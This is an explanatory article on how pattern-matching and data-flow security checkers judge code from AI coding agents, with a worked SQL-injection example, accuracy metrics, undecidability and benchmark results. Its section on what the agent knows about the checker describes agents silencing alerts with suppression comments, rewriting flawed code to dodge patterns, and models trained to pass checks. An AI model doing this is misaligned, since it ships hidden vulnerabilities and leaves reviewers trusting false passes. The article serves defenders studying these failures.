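# Pattern-matching policy checks on code written by AI agents: what they catch and what they miss

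## What a pattern-matching check does with a piece of code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a software project's files and running commands. It proposes its changes for merging, usually as a pull request. The project has policies, which are requirements its code must meet. Some concern security ("no SQL built from user input") and others concern the project's own design ("the data layer may not import web code"). Code that breaks a policy is a violation, whether or not anyone notices. A checker looks for violations by comparing the code with a list of rules, each with a pattern and a message. When a pattern matches, the checker issues an alert with the line number and the message.

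Checking code against security policies in this way is usually called static application security testing (SAST). It is "static" because the checker reads source code without running it. Security rules usually carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types. For example, SQL injection is CWE-89. A team that refuses to merge a change until the checker reports nothing is using the checker as a gate.

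Gates of this kind existed before coding agents, but agents have made them more attractive. Generated code now enters continuous integration, the automated builds and tests that run on every change, with less human review than before. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automated security checks have become necessary. Static checks are the easier kind to run, since they need neither a running program nor test inputs. Semgrep, which makes a widely used checker of the same name, says scans typically take a few seconds in an editor and under five minutes on a pull request.

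Pattern-matching checks also give the same alerts each time the same rules run on the same file. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on security flaws in generated code, calls static analyzers "fast and deterministic" but adds that when code omits a security check, there is often no pattern to match. Language models don't guarantee repeatable results. Lunghi and colleagues ran every experiment on their hosted models three times because the outputs varied even at the least random setting. They also froze a snapshot of 225 Semgrep rules for their study, since pattern-matching results are repeatable only while the rules stay the same.

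The last advantage of pattern matching is that a confident comment claiming a query is safe doesn't change whether a rule matches, though it may sway a language model reviewing the code. The exception is suppressions, which are comments or settings that switch an alert off. Most checkers accept them. Bandit, a free checker for Python, reports nothing on a line marked `# nosec`. Suppressions are meant for alerts that a person has reviewed and dismissed, but an agent with write access to the file can add the same comment.

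### One file, four checks

The Python file below looks up database records for visitors to a website. The policy on SQL and user input applies to it.

```python
from settings import TABLE

# Never write cursor.execute("SELECT ... " + name) here.

def find_user(request, cursor):
    name = request.GET["name"]
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

def read_name(request):
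    return request.GET["name"]

def find_order(request, cursor):
    name = read_name(request)
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = '" + name + "'")

def find_invoice(request, cursor):
    name = request.GET["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE payer = '" + name + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)

def count_rows(cursor):
    cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM " + TABLE)
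```

The three functions whose names begin with `find` break the policy. Each inserts the visitor's input into the text of a database command, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by some SQL can change what the command does. The fix is to pass the value to the database separately, as a query parameter, which GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* shows for almost the same code. `count_rows` also joins strings, but it follows the policy because `TABLE` is a fixed name from the project's settings that visitors can't change.

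A lexical check matches the text of the code. Suppose the rule is the regular expression `execute\(".*" \+`, which finds the word `execute`, an opening bracket, a quoted string and a plus sign on one line. It matches in `find_user` and `find_order`. It also matches in `count_rows` and in the comment, and both of these are false positives (alerts on code that complies). It misses `find_invoice` because the joining happens a line earlier. Semgrep's *Stop grepping code* (2020) lists cases in which the text-search tool grep misses a call because it runs over two lines or because the programmer imported the function under another name.

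Some early security scanners improved on this by first splitting the file into tokens, as a compiler does. In an example from Black Duck, a security tools vendor, tokenizing lets a scanner distinguish a call to the dangerous C function `gets` from a comment that mentions it or a harmless variable called `begetsNextChild`.

A syntactic check matches the tree of statements and expressions that a compiler or interpreter builds from the text. Semgrep's basic mode parses the rule and the source code with the same parser, then searches for the rule's tree inside the code's tree. A rule for "a call to `execute` whose argument joins a string to something" doesn't match the comment, because the tree has no call there. Line breaks no longer matter. The check still wrongly flags `count_rows`, and it still misses `find_invoice` because the argument there is a plain variable.

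Data-flow analysis traces how values move through the program. Taint tracking is the form that matters for injection. Semgrep explains that a taint rule specifies sources, where untrusted data enters, sinks, where that data would do harm, and any sanitizers that make it safe on the way. The analysis reports a sink if tainted data can reach it unsanitized. Here the source is a read from `request.GET` and the sink is `execute`. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes taint tracking from plain data flow, which follows a value only as long as it stays the same. This example needs taint tracking because joining strings makes a new value.

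What the check finds depends heavily on how far it traces data. An analysis that stays inside one function connects source and sink in `find_user` and `find_invoice` and doesn't flag `count_rows`. It misses `find_order` because `read_name` reads the request, and nothing inside `find_order` marks the result as untrusted. An analysis of the whole program follows the value out of `read_name`, so it catches `find_order` as well.

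| Place in the file | Breaks the policy? | Text match | Structure match | Data flow within a function | Data flow across functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | No | False positive | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| `find_user` | Yes | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| `find_order` (input through another function) | Yes | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| `find_invoice` (query built on an earlier line) | Yes | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
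| `count_rows` (fixed table name) | No | False positive | False positive | No alert | No alert |

The two cruder checks get `find_order` right only because they don't track where `name` came from, which is also why they get `count_rows` wrong. Moving from structure matching to single-function data flow therefore removes a false alarm and finds one more violation, but misses a violation that structure matching caught.

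The right-hand column is clean largely because the file is small. According to GitHub's documentation, in real programs the source code of library functions may be unavailable, some call targets only become known at run time, several names can refer to one value, and the graph of all flows can be very large and slow to compute. The lists of sources and sinks can also lead to errors. Lunghi and colleagues cite work on FlowDroid, a mature taint analyzer for Android, which misses some flows and reports others that don't exist because its lists are fixed and ignore what the application is for.

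### Where the common tools sit

Bandit works on the syntax tree of Python code. Its *B608* rule looks for strings that resemble SQL inside any string-building operation. It gives a match low confidence, or medium confidence if the string is directly inside a call to `execute`. On the file above, it should report `find_user`, `find_order` and `count_rows` with medium confidence and `find_invoice` with low confidence. A team that filters out low-confidence alerts, as Lunghi and colleagues did in their experiments, would miss the real violation in `find_invoice` but still see the false positive.

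Where Semgrep falls on the scale depends on the edition. The free Community Edition matches structure and tracks taint within a function. In an example much like `find_order` in Semgrep's documentation, the free edition reports a query joined to direct user input but misses the same input when a wrapper function fetches it. The paid engine reports both. It also recognizes a table name imported from a file of constants, so it avoids a false alarm. Semgrep's project page warns that for security the free edition "will miss many true positives", though the company has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the paid edition. Taint mode also gives up some accuracy for speed. It considers paths that the program can never take, and it skips language constructs it does not support without failing, so someone looking at the gate would see an ordinary pass.

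SonarQube, another widely used checker, has two separate rules for SQL injection. According to SonarSource's *Security-related rules*, one tracks tainted data from source to sink, and the other flags dynamically built SQL "whether or not the input is tainted". Java, Python and Go have both rules, Ruby has only the second, and C and C++ have neither. SonarSource says elsewhere that the taint rules come with the commercial editions, not the free Community Build. Kotlin has only the taint rule, so a Kotlin project on the free build appears to have no SQL injection check.

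CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, is among the checks that analyze code most deeply. It stores the program in a database and runs queries over its data flow, across functions when a query requires it. When a user asked in a GitHub thread why CodeQL had ignored a suspicious string, the reply was that code that only builds and returns SQL counts as safe. To be reported, the string must contain user-controlled data and reach code that executes it. CodeQL should report exactly the three violations in the example file, provided that its models classify `request` as web input.

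Of the 246 academic analyzers surveyed in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), 191 analyze data flow and only 24 look at structural elements such as particular calls. A team that installs free tools with default settings gets shallower analysis than that literature might suggest.

### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Measuring and comparing checkers' accuracy requires an oracle, which is an independent way to establish whether code breaks the policy, such as a working exploit, a security test or expert judgment. Each case then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the code breaks the policy and whether the checker flags it. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 changes from an agent, of which 100 break a policy.

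| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change breaks the policy | 60 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Change complies | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real violations that the checker reports:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 60 / 100 = 60%

Precision is the share of alerts that are real violations:

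Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 60 / 150 = 40%

The false positive rate is the share of compliant changes that get an alert anyway:

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900 = 10%

People often confuse the last two. Here 10% of compliant changes trigger an alert, yet 60% of all alerts are false, because compliant changes far outnumber violations. Precision also depends on how often the agent breaks the policy, even when the checker stays the same. If the agent improved and only 20 changes in 1,000 broke the policy, the same recall and false positive rate would give 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, and precision would drop to about 11%.

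For someone deciding whether to trust a pass, the "no alert" column matters more than any of the three formulas. A scan without alerts lowers the chance that a change is a violation from 10% to 40 in 850, a little under 5%. That reduction is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the change complies.

Published figures depend on what the researchers counted. Lunghi and colleagues count a whole program as flagged if it has at least one alert, so an insecure program scores as a hit even when the alert concerns something other than the real weakness. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents and rule violations, uses a stricter rule. It plants 31 defects in pull requests and credits a tool only for a finding within three lines of the defect, or anywhere in the file when the defect is a missing test. The labels used as ground truth can also be unreliable. When Lunghi's team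 asked two experienced engineers to label the same 50 generated programs as secure or not, the two agreed on 33. Many evaluations have little or no ground truth. Among the papers in Hermann and colleagues' survey, only 43 report precision, 39 recall and 9 a false positive rate, while 182 simply show that the tool finds something.

### What the agent knows about the checker

All these rates describe a checker together with a particular supply of code, and the supply can react to the checker.

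In the simplest case, the agent writes code without ever seeing the checker, and somebody scans the result. *Fixed or Deleted?* tests nine free tools this way by running them over fixed pull requests with no agent involved. Recall is then the share of violations the checker catches. With the invented counts above, a gate stops 60 violations and lets 40 through.

Often, though, the agent receives the alerts and edits its code until they are gone. Suppose it properly repairs 45 of the 60 flagged violations and rewrites the other 15 so that the pattern no longer matches but the weakness remains. The team now merges 55 violations instead of 40, all of which passed the check. This split is hypothetical, but Lunghi and colleagues found a real gap between removing alerts and improving security. They compared analyzer-guided generation with unguided generation twelve times on a benchmark of tasks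 that tend to trigger alerts. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all twelve comparisons, but the independent oracle confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. Rewrites that hide a weakness from the analyzer may not explain all of the difference, because some fixes broke the program, and a program can also lose the flagged weakness but keep another that the analyzer never reported.

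The strongest pressure comes from training or selecting a model to pass the check. A developer might reward a model in training for code that raises no alerts, or a team might generate ten versions of a change and keep whichever raises none. This can work even if the model never sees an alert. In PromSec, an older method that Lunghi and colleagues retested, the model never receives Bandit's report, but the surrounding procedure uses Bandit's count of weakness types as its objective and to decide when to stop. Scoring such a system with Bandit would be circular. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

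A detection rate measured on code written without sight of the checker may not hold in the other two cases. It can fall even if the model isn't trying to evade the checker. For example, a model that has learned to use query parameters everywhere no longer produces the violations that the SQL rule used to catch, so its remaining violations are mostly of kinds the rule always missed. Recall alone cannot distinguish this model from one that has learned to write injectable queries in a form the rule doesn't match, but using an oracle to count the violations left in the merged code can.

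## Which policies can be written as patterns

The SQL policy suits a checker fairly well because every violation in the example file contains a call to `execute` that a rule can start from. Many policies have no such starting point. If a team sorts its policies before writing rules, it learns early which ones a checker can decide and which need rewording or a human reviewer.

### Sorting the policies

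Policies usually start as prose in contributor guides, coding standards and the instruction files that projects write for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. Much of that prose is about how the agent should work rather than the code it writes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, found rules about the code and its artefacts in 88.7% of repositories, rules about workflow in 85.4% and rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%. The most common specific subject, in about half of the repositories, is verifying the work before declaring it done. Scanning the source code can't show whether the agent did that, so such rules must be enforced another way.

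The remaining text has to be split into single rules. *Still Manual?* (2026) describes a system that turns written standards into settings for linters, which are checkers for style and common mistakes. The system starts with this step because standards mix rules with explanations and may put several rules into one sentence. For example, "Validate all input and never log passwords" requires one thing and bans another, and each needs a different kind of check.

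Whether a policy can be written as a pattern depends first on whether a violation is something in the code or something missing from it. A banned call is the easy case. For example, the Linux kernel project has removed `strncpy`, a C function for copying text that can leave the copy without its end marker. A syntactic rule can find direct calls to it by name, without checking anything else.

Code violates the policy "every request that changes an account must first check the user's permission" when that check is missing. *SPLASH* pointed out that static analyzers are weak at detecting missing checks. In its tests, analyzers reported a weakness of the relevant type in 15% of the programs that worked but were insecure, and in 12% of the secure ones, though these figures don't separate missing checks from other flaws.

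A check for something missing needs a trigger that picks out the places where the policy applies and a condition that must hold there. For the permission policy, the trigger might be "a function registered as a web address that accepts changes" and the condition "it calls the permission checker before anything else". *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow repositories' own rules, divides its checks this way. Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for each of 823 mandatory rules, working from the rule restated as a single requirement, plus its trigger if it had one. Another 166 rules used only "should" and got no check. A trigger that is too narrow hides violations. When a trigger finds nothing, the benchmark records "inapplicable", so that an agent gets no credit for a rule that never came up. An ordinary gate shows a pass whether the trigger missed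 a violation or the rule never came up.

Whether a pattern can check a policy also depends on whether one file holds all the evidence. A tool can check "The data layer may not import web code" for direct imports one file at a time, because each import is a single line and the file's folder shows which layer it belongs to. But if the policy is "Whoever renames a function must update its callers", the broken call may sit in a file that the change never touched, and a gate that scans only changed files will miss it. MISRA C, a coding standard for critical software written in C, labels its rules by how much code a check needs. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (2020) explains that a tool can check a "single translation unit" rule one source file at a time, while a "system" rule may require all the source code in the program.

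Other policies, such as "an allocation must be large enough for what the program puts in it", depend on the values that variables take while the program runs. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) gives a rule of thumb for recognizing them. A tool can in principle check a policy exactly if the policy depends only on things known when the program compiles, such as types, names and syntax. Exact checking is almost certainly impossible if the policy depends on the contents of a variable that can change, or on whether execution ever reaches a certain line.

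Policies that depend on what the code is for are the hardest to write as patterns. Under the policy "Customers may see only their own invoices", a query for all invoices is a violation on a customer's page but correct in the accounts department's tool. Nothing in the query's structure shows the difference. Even naming conventions can depend on context. *Checkstyle+* (2025) points out that the Java linter Checkstyle can verify that a class name begins with a capital letter, but can't determine whether a variable name is meaningful in its context.

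Policies of this last kind should go to a reviewer, human or machine. *ContextCov* (2026), a system that turns agents' instruction files into checks, generates executable Python for most kinds of constraint but produces a reviewer's checklist for architectural rules that depend on meaning. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) recommends leaving out of the instruction file any rule that a linter already enforces, because such rules take the model's attention away from architectural constraints, domain rules and safety policies.

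Real policies often combine several of these difficulties. The permission policy is violated when a check is missing, the check may be in another file, and the right permission depends on what the function does. A checker can still confirm that every function the policy covers performs some permission check, so the reviewer only has to decide whether it checks the right permission.

A few policies should be sent back to their writers for revision. MISRA C's Rule 2.2 bans code that runs but could be removed without affecting the program's behaviour. Proving compliance would require comparing the program, on every possible input, with every version of it that lacks some of its operations. Bagnara and colleagues argue that such a rule serves no purpose, because its users either unknowingly fake compliance or file a standing exception. They suggest instead asking developers to minimize unjustified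 code of this kind.

### Why a general checker must sometimes fail

The rule of thumb rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers any yes-or-no question about what a program does when it runs, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, so computer scientists call it undecidable.

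The proof builds on an older result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a function `halts` could always do this correctly. One could then write a program that calls `halts` on its own source code, loops forever if `halts` returns "it finishes", and stops if `halts` returns "it runs forever". Whatever `halts` returns for this program is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

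Bagnara and colleagues show that no checker can always determine whether a program contains an ordinary bug such as division by zero. If one could, it could also determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible. To test whether a program finishes, one would replace its divisions by zero with harmless code, add a new division by zero just before every point where the program ends, and run the checker on the result. The altered program divides by zero exactly when the original finishes. The same construction works with an injectable SQL query in place of the division.

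Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly answers a nontrivial question about behavior for every program, but many real programs are easy to check. The theorem doesn't give an error rate, so a team still has to measure one. It also doesn't apply to questions about the code's form, such as whether a file contains a call to `strncpy`.

When a checker can't decide whether code violates a policy, it can report nothing and risk missing a violation, raise an alert that may be false, or return "don't know". Bagnara and colleagues say that several tools only ever return yes or no, because they can't detect the cases they are unable to decide. They consider a tool that reports nothing in such cases unsuitable for safety or security work. They accept one that over-reports, although too many false alarms make it ineffective. If a checker is used to gate merges, someone has to choose whether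 "don't know" blocks the merge. A pattern-matching checker usually lets undecided cases through by default, because code that matches no pattern raises no alert.

In MISRA C, 158 rules depend only on the source code and the compiler. Of these, 37 are undecidable, so a tool could in principle check exactly the other three-quarters or so. The share would probably be lower for a typical list of security policies, because most properties that matter for safety and security are undecidable.

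### Replacing a policy with a rule about form

A policy can get around the theorem by restricting the form of the code rather than its behavior. A checker can decide exactly whether code keeps to the required form, but it will also reject some code that would have been fine.

Some undecidable rules can be replaced with stricter, checkable ones with almost no drawback. MISRA C's Rule 22.5 forbids a program from looking inside the data structure that represents an open file. The rule is undecidable only because it makes an exception for code that can never run, and no tool can always identify such code. Removing the exception makes the check simple, and Bagnara and colleagues see no point in the exception. Rule 9.1 forbids reading a local variable before the program has given it a value. A stricter version requires a value when the variable is declared, and the GCC and Clang compilers can now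 supply one automatically with at most negligible slowdown. Tightening Rule 17.2, which bans functions that call themselves, restricts programmers more. A version that tools can check exactly must also forbid calls through function pointers, which programmers need for some legitimate designs.

Bagnara and colleagues reviewed all 37 undecidable rules and judged that 25 have a useful stricter version that catches every violation. By their ratings, the stricter version hardly burdens developers for 4 of these rules, takes some care and rewriting for 9, and can be troublesome or seriously limiting for the other 12.

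The same approach works on the kinds of policy that an agent's code has to meet:

| Policy | Rule about form | Acceptable code that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No SQL built from user input | The query passed to `execute` must be a fixed string, written in the call | Queries that join in a fixed table name |
| Every request that changes an account checks permission | Every web address declares a permission or carries an explicit "public" marker | Functions that a shared wrapper already protects |
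| The data layer doesn't depend on web code | Data-layer files may import only from a list of packages | An import of one harmless constant |
| No memory errors in this Rust package | No `unsafe` blocks, where Rust relaxes its memory-safety guarantees | Correct low-level code that needs `unsafe` |
| No accidental fall-through between the cases of a C `switch` | Every case ends in `break`, `fallthrough` or another listed statement | Deliberate fall-through without the marker |

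The fixed-string rule finds all three violations in the previous section's example file with a purely syntactic check. It rejects the variable in `find_invoice`, which the rule for joined strings let through. Like the rule for joined strings, it also flags `count_rows`, so the team would have to rewrite a harmless function or make an exception for it.

Listing what the code may do works better than listing what it may not, because an allow-list rejects any form it doesn't include, even dangerous ones its author didn't think of. But it applies only to the interfaces it names. If the project's database library has a second function that runs SQL, that function needs its own entry.

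The `switch` rule comes from the Linux kernel documentation's *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions*. In C, a case without a `break` runs on into the next one, and a reader often can't tell whether the programmer meant it. After a long list of flaws caused by missing `break` statements, the kernel developers introduced the `fallthrough` marker and banned implicit fall-through. A checker can now flag any case that runs on without the marker. The marker records the programmer's decision but doesn't show that it was right. Similarly, an agent that writes "public" on the wrong web address passes the permission rule, though a reviewer can see the word in the change.

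Strict rules that reject some good code have never been popular. Guidelines have to be acceptable to developers as well as prevent harm, and Bagnara and colleagues think this is why standards contain so many undecidable rules. Coding agents probably make strict rules easier to accept, because an agent can rewrite a rejected line without frustrating a developer, although the rewrite takes some computing time and may make the code less clear.

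### A multiplication that wraps around

Memory allocation in C shows why a policy about values defeats a syntactic rule. The example comes from Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, a study of vulnerabilities in AI-written code. This line reserves memory for `n` integers of 4 bytes each:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Suppose that the machine calculates sizes with unsigned 32-bit numbers. These run from 0 to 2^32 − 1, and a result that is too large wraps around to the start, like a car's odometer. For n = 2^30 + 1, the calculation is:

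4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program allocates 4 bytes, enough for one integer, but then uses the array as if it had room for more than a billion. As it fills the array, it overwrites the memory after those 4 bytes.

Now put a limit in front of the same call:

```c
if (n > 1000) return NULL;
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This version is safe because the request can't exceed 4,000 bytes. The allocation line is identical in both versions, so a rule that matches a multiplication inside `malloc` flags both, and a rule that ignores such multiplications misses both. The rule could accept calls that follow a comparison, but it would then have to determine whether the limit is low enough, and the limit may well be in a caller. Taint tracking can show whether `n` came from outside, but not how large `n` can get.

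You also can't tell from the line alone whether the overflow can happen. On a typical 64-bit system, C calculates this size with 64-bit numbers. The same `n` then gives a request for 4,294,967,300 bytes, about 4.3 gigabytes, which the system either grants or refuses. The result would wrap around to 4 only at n = 2^62 + 1, which doesn't fit in a 32-bit variable. The same source code can therefore break the policy on a small embedded device and comply on a server. Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find that n = 2^30 + 1 triggers the fault. Their overflow condition assumes unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, so the result holds only under that assumption.

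The Linux kernel documentation tells programmers not to calculate sizes inside the arguments of an allocation function. Instead of `kmalloc(count * size, GFP_KERNEL)`, they must write `kmalloc_array(count, size, GFP_KERNEL)`, which receives the two numbers separately and refuses the request if their product is too large. For more complicated sizes, the kernel has helper functions that stop at the largest possible number instead of wrapping around. A checker can enforce this rule without information about `count` or the width of the machine's numbers, so it rejects `count * size` even when `count` can never exceed 1,000.

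Even so, the rule doesn't cover the whole policy. As worded, it applies only to arithmetic inside the argument, but a size calculated on an earlier line can overflow just as easily. A stricter version would allow plain `kmalloc` only for sizes fixed at compile time and require the array functions or helpers everywhere else.

Developers may ignore rules that only warn. The Linux kernel's developers used to mark outdated functions with an attribute that produced a warning during the build. The attribute no longer produces one, because they want builds without warnings and, according to the kernel documentation, nobody was acting on these. Developers must now either remove an outdated function completely or add it to the published list. They replaced every call to `strncpy` with a safer alternative and then removed the function.

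### Default rules and a project's own policies

A team that uses a free checker with its default settings relies on rules that others wrote for code in general. *Fixed or Deleted?* shows how little of a project's own policy such rules may cover. For this study, Laura Wynter of Singapore Management University prepared 30 pull requests for copies of ten well-known open-source projects. Each request added a small, plausible feature in the project's own style. She left five correct and planted 31 defects across the other 25.

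Three of the 25 pull requests contained a defect visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Eight broke a project convention, for example by printing to the console from service code or starting raw threads in the storage layer. Nine broke an architecture rule, such as the ban on importing web code into the data layer or the requirement that a new command come with a test. The other five each had two or three defects of different classes, 11 in total. Before opening each pull request, Wynter wrote a precise test for every defect and checked that it matched the changed code but not the original.

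The nine free tools, with their default or standard settings, found few of these defects:

| Checker | Defects in languages it covers | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust build with Clippy, Rust's standard linter | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep Community Edition | 31 | 2 |
| Pylint (Python) | 7 | 1 |
| SonarQube Community Build | 9 | 1 |
| clang-tidy and cppcheck (C++) | 12 | 0 |
| Ruff (Python) | 7 | 0 |
| ESLint (TypeScript) | 1 | 0 |
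| PMD (Java) | 1 | 0 |
| All nine free tools together | 31 | 8 |
| CodeAssure (commercial) | 31 | 31 |

The comparison favors CodeAssure, and *Fixed or Deleted?* doesn't present it as a fair test of the products. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the checker was configured with each project's rules, including the types of rule she planted violations of. The free tools had none of these rules. Semgrep and SonarQube accept custom rules, and a ban on raw threads in one folder looks easy to write, so their scores of 2 and 1 don't show how well they would do with some preparation. CodeAssure's perfect score also slightly overstates its performance, because a defect counted as found if the checker reported any one of the affected lines, and seven of its detections were partial.

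The free tools scored low, and the 23 defects they missed all broke project-specific conventions, layering rules or requirements to include a test. None of the tools has such rules by default. Deeper analysis would not have helped much, because data-flow tracking can't show that a particular project keeps threads out of its storage layer.

The best of the nine was a compiler with a linter, and a team can copy what made it work. One of the six problems it found was a use of Rust's standard library in a package whose settings rule it out. Another was `unsafe` code in Tock, an operating system whose package settings forbid it. In both cases the project had already put its policy into the build as a rule about the code's form. A third was a broken rename, which any compiler of a statically typed language would reject. The Java project also contained a broken rename that a build would have caught,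 but Wynter didn't run that build.

The remaining three were forbidden dependencies between packages, and the build failed only because each happened to create a cycle, with two packages depending on each other. A forbidden dependency that doesn't create a cycle compiles without error, so a team that wants to enforce its layers needs an explicit rule about which packages may depend on which.

How easily a team can write its own rules depends on the tool. Of the 246 academic analyzers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed, 240 have their checks hardcoded in the source, and only six papers mention making the analyzer easy to extend. The common free tools are easier to extend, and language models can now do much of the drafting. In *ContextCov*, a coding agent writes the checks, tries each one on the repository, and revises it when the results look like false positives. Developers can edit or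 disable the checks before they take effect, and running them requires no further calls to a model. *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (2026) describes Merlin, a system that turns a question about a codebase into a CodeQL query. Its test users had never worked with CodeQL, yet a cursory look at the query made them confident that the analysis was exhaustive. Testing the rule on known violations is a better basis for confidence. The 823 checks in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* show that a model can produce a check for nearly anything, but the benchmark's designers still made reviewing each trigger a separate step.

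If the build system can express a policy, it is usually a better place to enforce it than a pattern check. If each layer is a separate package with a list of the packages it may use, code that imports anything else doesn't compile, and there is no alert to dismiss. An agent that can edit the list can permit its own import, so changes to build settings and rule files need an owner's approval. In Wynter's experiments, the agents could read the projects' rule files but not change them.

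## How many known vulnerabilities the tools find in human-written code

Standard rule sets target common security flaws but don't cover a project's own conventions. Researchers have tested for years how well the tools find security flaws, mostly in human-written code. Published detection rates range from zero to around 80%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers built their tests.

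### Reading a benchmark

A benchmark needs code with flaws whose locations are already known. Some researchers use synthetic programs, each built around a single flaw. Others draw on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog of security flaws in released software. If a CVE entry names the commit that fixed the flaw, the version just before that commit serves as the vulnerable sample, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was. A few benchmarks use teaching applications deliberately written with many flaws.

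The researcher must then decide when an alert counts as finding the flaw, and that decision can affect the result more than the choice of tool. Li, Chen and colleagues ran seven free scanners on 165 Java programs with one CVE each and scored the same output in several ways (*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, 2023). The table shows how many flaws three of the scanners found, including Horusec, whose rules are regular expressions.

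| What counts as finding the flaw | Semgrep | Horusec | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert in a vulnerable file | 60 | 57 | 24 |
| An alert in a vulnerable file with the right broad class of weakness | 31 | 38 | 15 |
| Any alert in a vulnerable method | 37 | 46 | 20 |
| An alert in a vulnerable method with the right broad class | 17 | 28 | 13 |
| The same, after a manual check of the exact weakness type | 9 | 21 | 11 |

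On the same output, Semgrep's detection rate falls from 36% under the loosest count to 5% under the strictest, and its rank falls from first of the three tools to last. The loosest count includes alerts unrelated to the flaw. The strictest may be unfair, since an alert with the wrong CWE number can still lead a reviewer to the right line.

Matching scanner alerts to known vulnerabilities by line is awkward, because scanners tend to flag the place where a flaw does its damage, while a CVE record may point to the mistake that caused it. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) gives an example from the XML library libxml2. A length calculation on the third line of a function can overflow, but the scanners flagged the memory allocation and the text copy further down. Lipp's team therefore matched alerts by function. Where they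 could check, the cause and the damage were in the same function for 92% of vulnerabilities on average.

A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a scanner that flagged every file would find every flaw. One way to count false alarms is to scan the repaired code too. When Li's team did this, SpotBugs with its security plugin still reported 16 of the 17 flaws it had found, even though the patch had removed them. CodeQL still reported 5 of 11 and Horusec 6 of 21. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) instead labels traps, which are code that looks dangerous but isn't. In one trap, a login function passes user input to a database library that automatically turns it into a query parameter.

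### Why synthetic suites flatter the tools

The OWASP Benchmark is a set of 2,740 short Java test cases, of which 1,415 contain a flaw and 1,325 only appear to. Li and colleagues tested seven tools on it, and the scanner Contrast did best, with an F1 score of 84.4%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.) But Contrast found only one flaw in the 165 real programs. Horusec scored only about 30% on the benchmark but came first on the real programs, so a tool's rank on the benchmark doesn't reliably predict how it will rank on real code.

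Path traversal shows why there is a difference. In this attack, someone puts `../` into a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. A typical OWASP case reads a cookie and opens the file it names a few lines later, in the same method. In CVE-2018-9159, a real flaw, one method cleans the path incompletely and stores it in an object's field, and another method later reads the field and opens the file. To find this flaw, a scanner has to connect the two methods through the field and establish that the cleaning was inadequate. CodeQL and SpotBugs found only 16.7% of the real path traversal flaws.

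The Juliet Test Suite does the same for C and C++. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which Infer, an analyzer from Meta, found an average of 79% of Juliet's flaws across four categories of weakness. In their own test on real C programs, Infer was among the weakest of six tools, though they had to use an old release to get it running. Synthetic flaws like Juliet's usually change a single instruction, for example by making an array index off by one.

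The suites are still a quick way to find out whether a rule works at all. Horusec missed every path traversal case in the OWASP suite despite having three rules for the weakness. Li's team found that the rules matched only one hard-coded form.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

Lipp and colleagues ran six analyzers on 27 open-source programs, nearly all in C, with 192 known vulnerabilities. Their headline result is that the tools miss between 47% and 80%, which sounds like a range from the best tool to the worst. In fact all the figures belong to the best single tool, a commercial product that the team doesn't name, and they differ only in the matching criterion:

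| What counts as finding the flaw | Missed by the best tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any alert in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| Any alert in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| Right class of weakness, in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Right class of weakness, in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The other five tools missed more. CodeQL did poorly partly because it produced no results for Binutils, a collection of 19 programs, after running for more than two weeks. The team therefore counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as missed.

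The Java results were even lower. In Li's study, the best single tool, Horusec, found 21 of the 165 flaws (12.7%), and all seven tools together found 48 (29.1%). No tool found any of the 38 flaws in jackson-databind, a library that converts Java objects to and from JSON. Without that library, the seven tools together would have found 38% of the flaws.

In *Semgrep∗* (2024), Bennett, Hall and colleagues tested four tools on production code with known vulnerabilities. Individual tools found between 11.2% and 26.5% of the vulnerabilities, and the four together found 38.8%.

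These figures come from old versions of the tools. Lipp's team used a CodeQL release from May 2020, and Li's team used Semgrep 0.108, which has since passed version 1.160.

### What newer releases find

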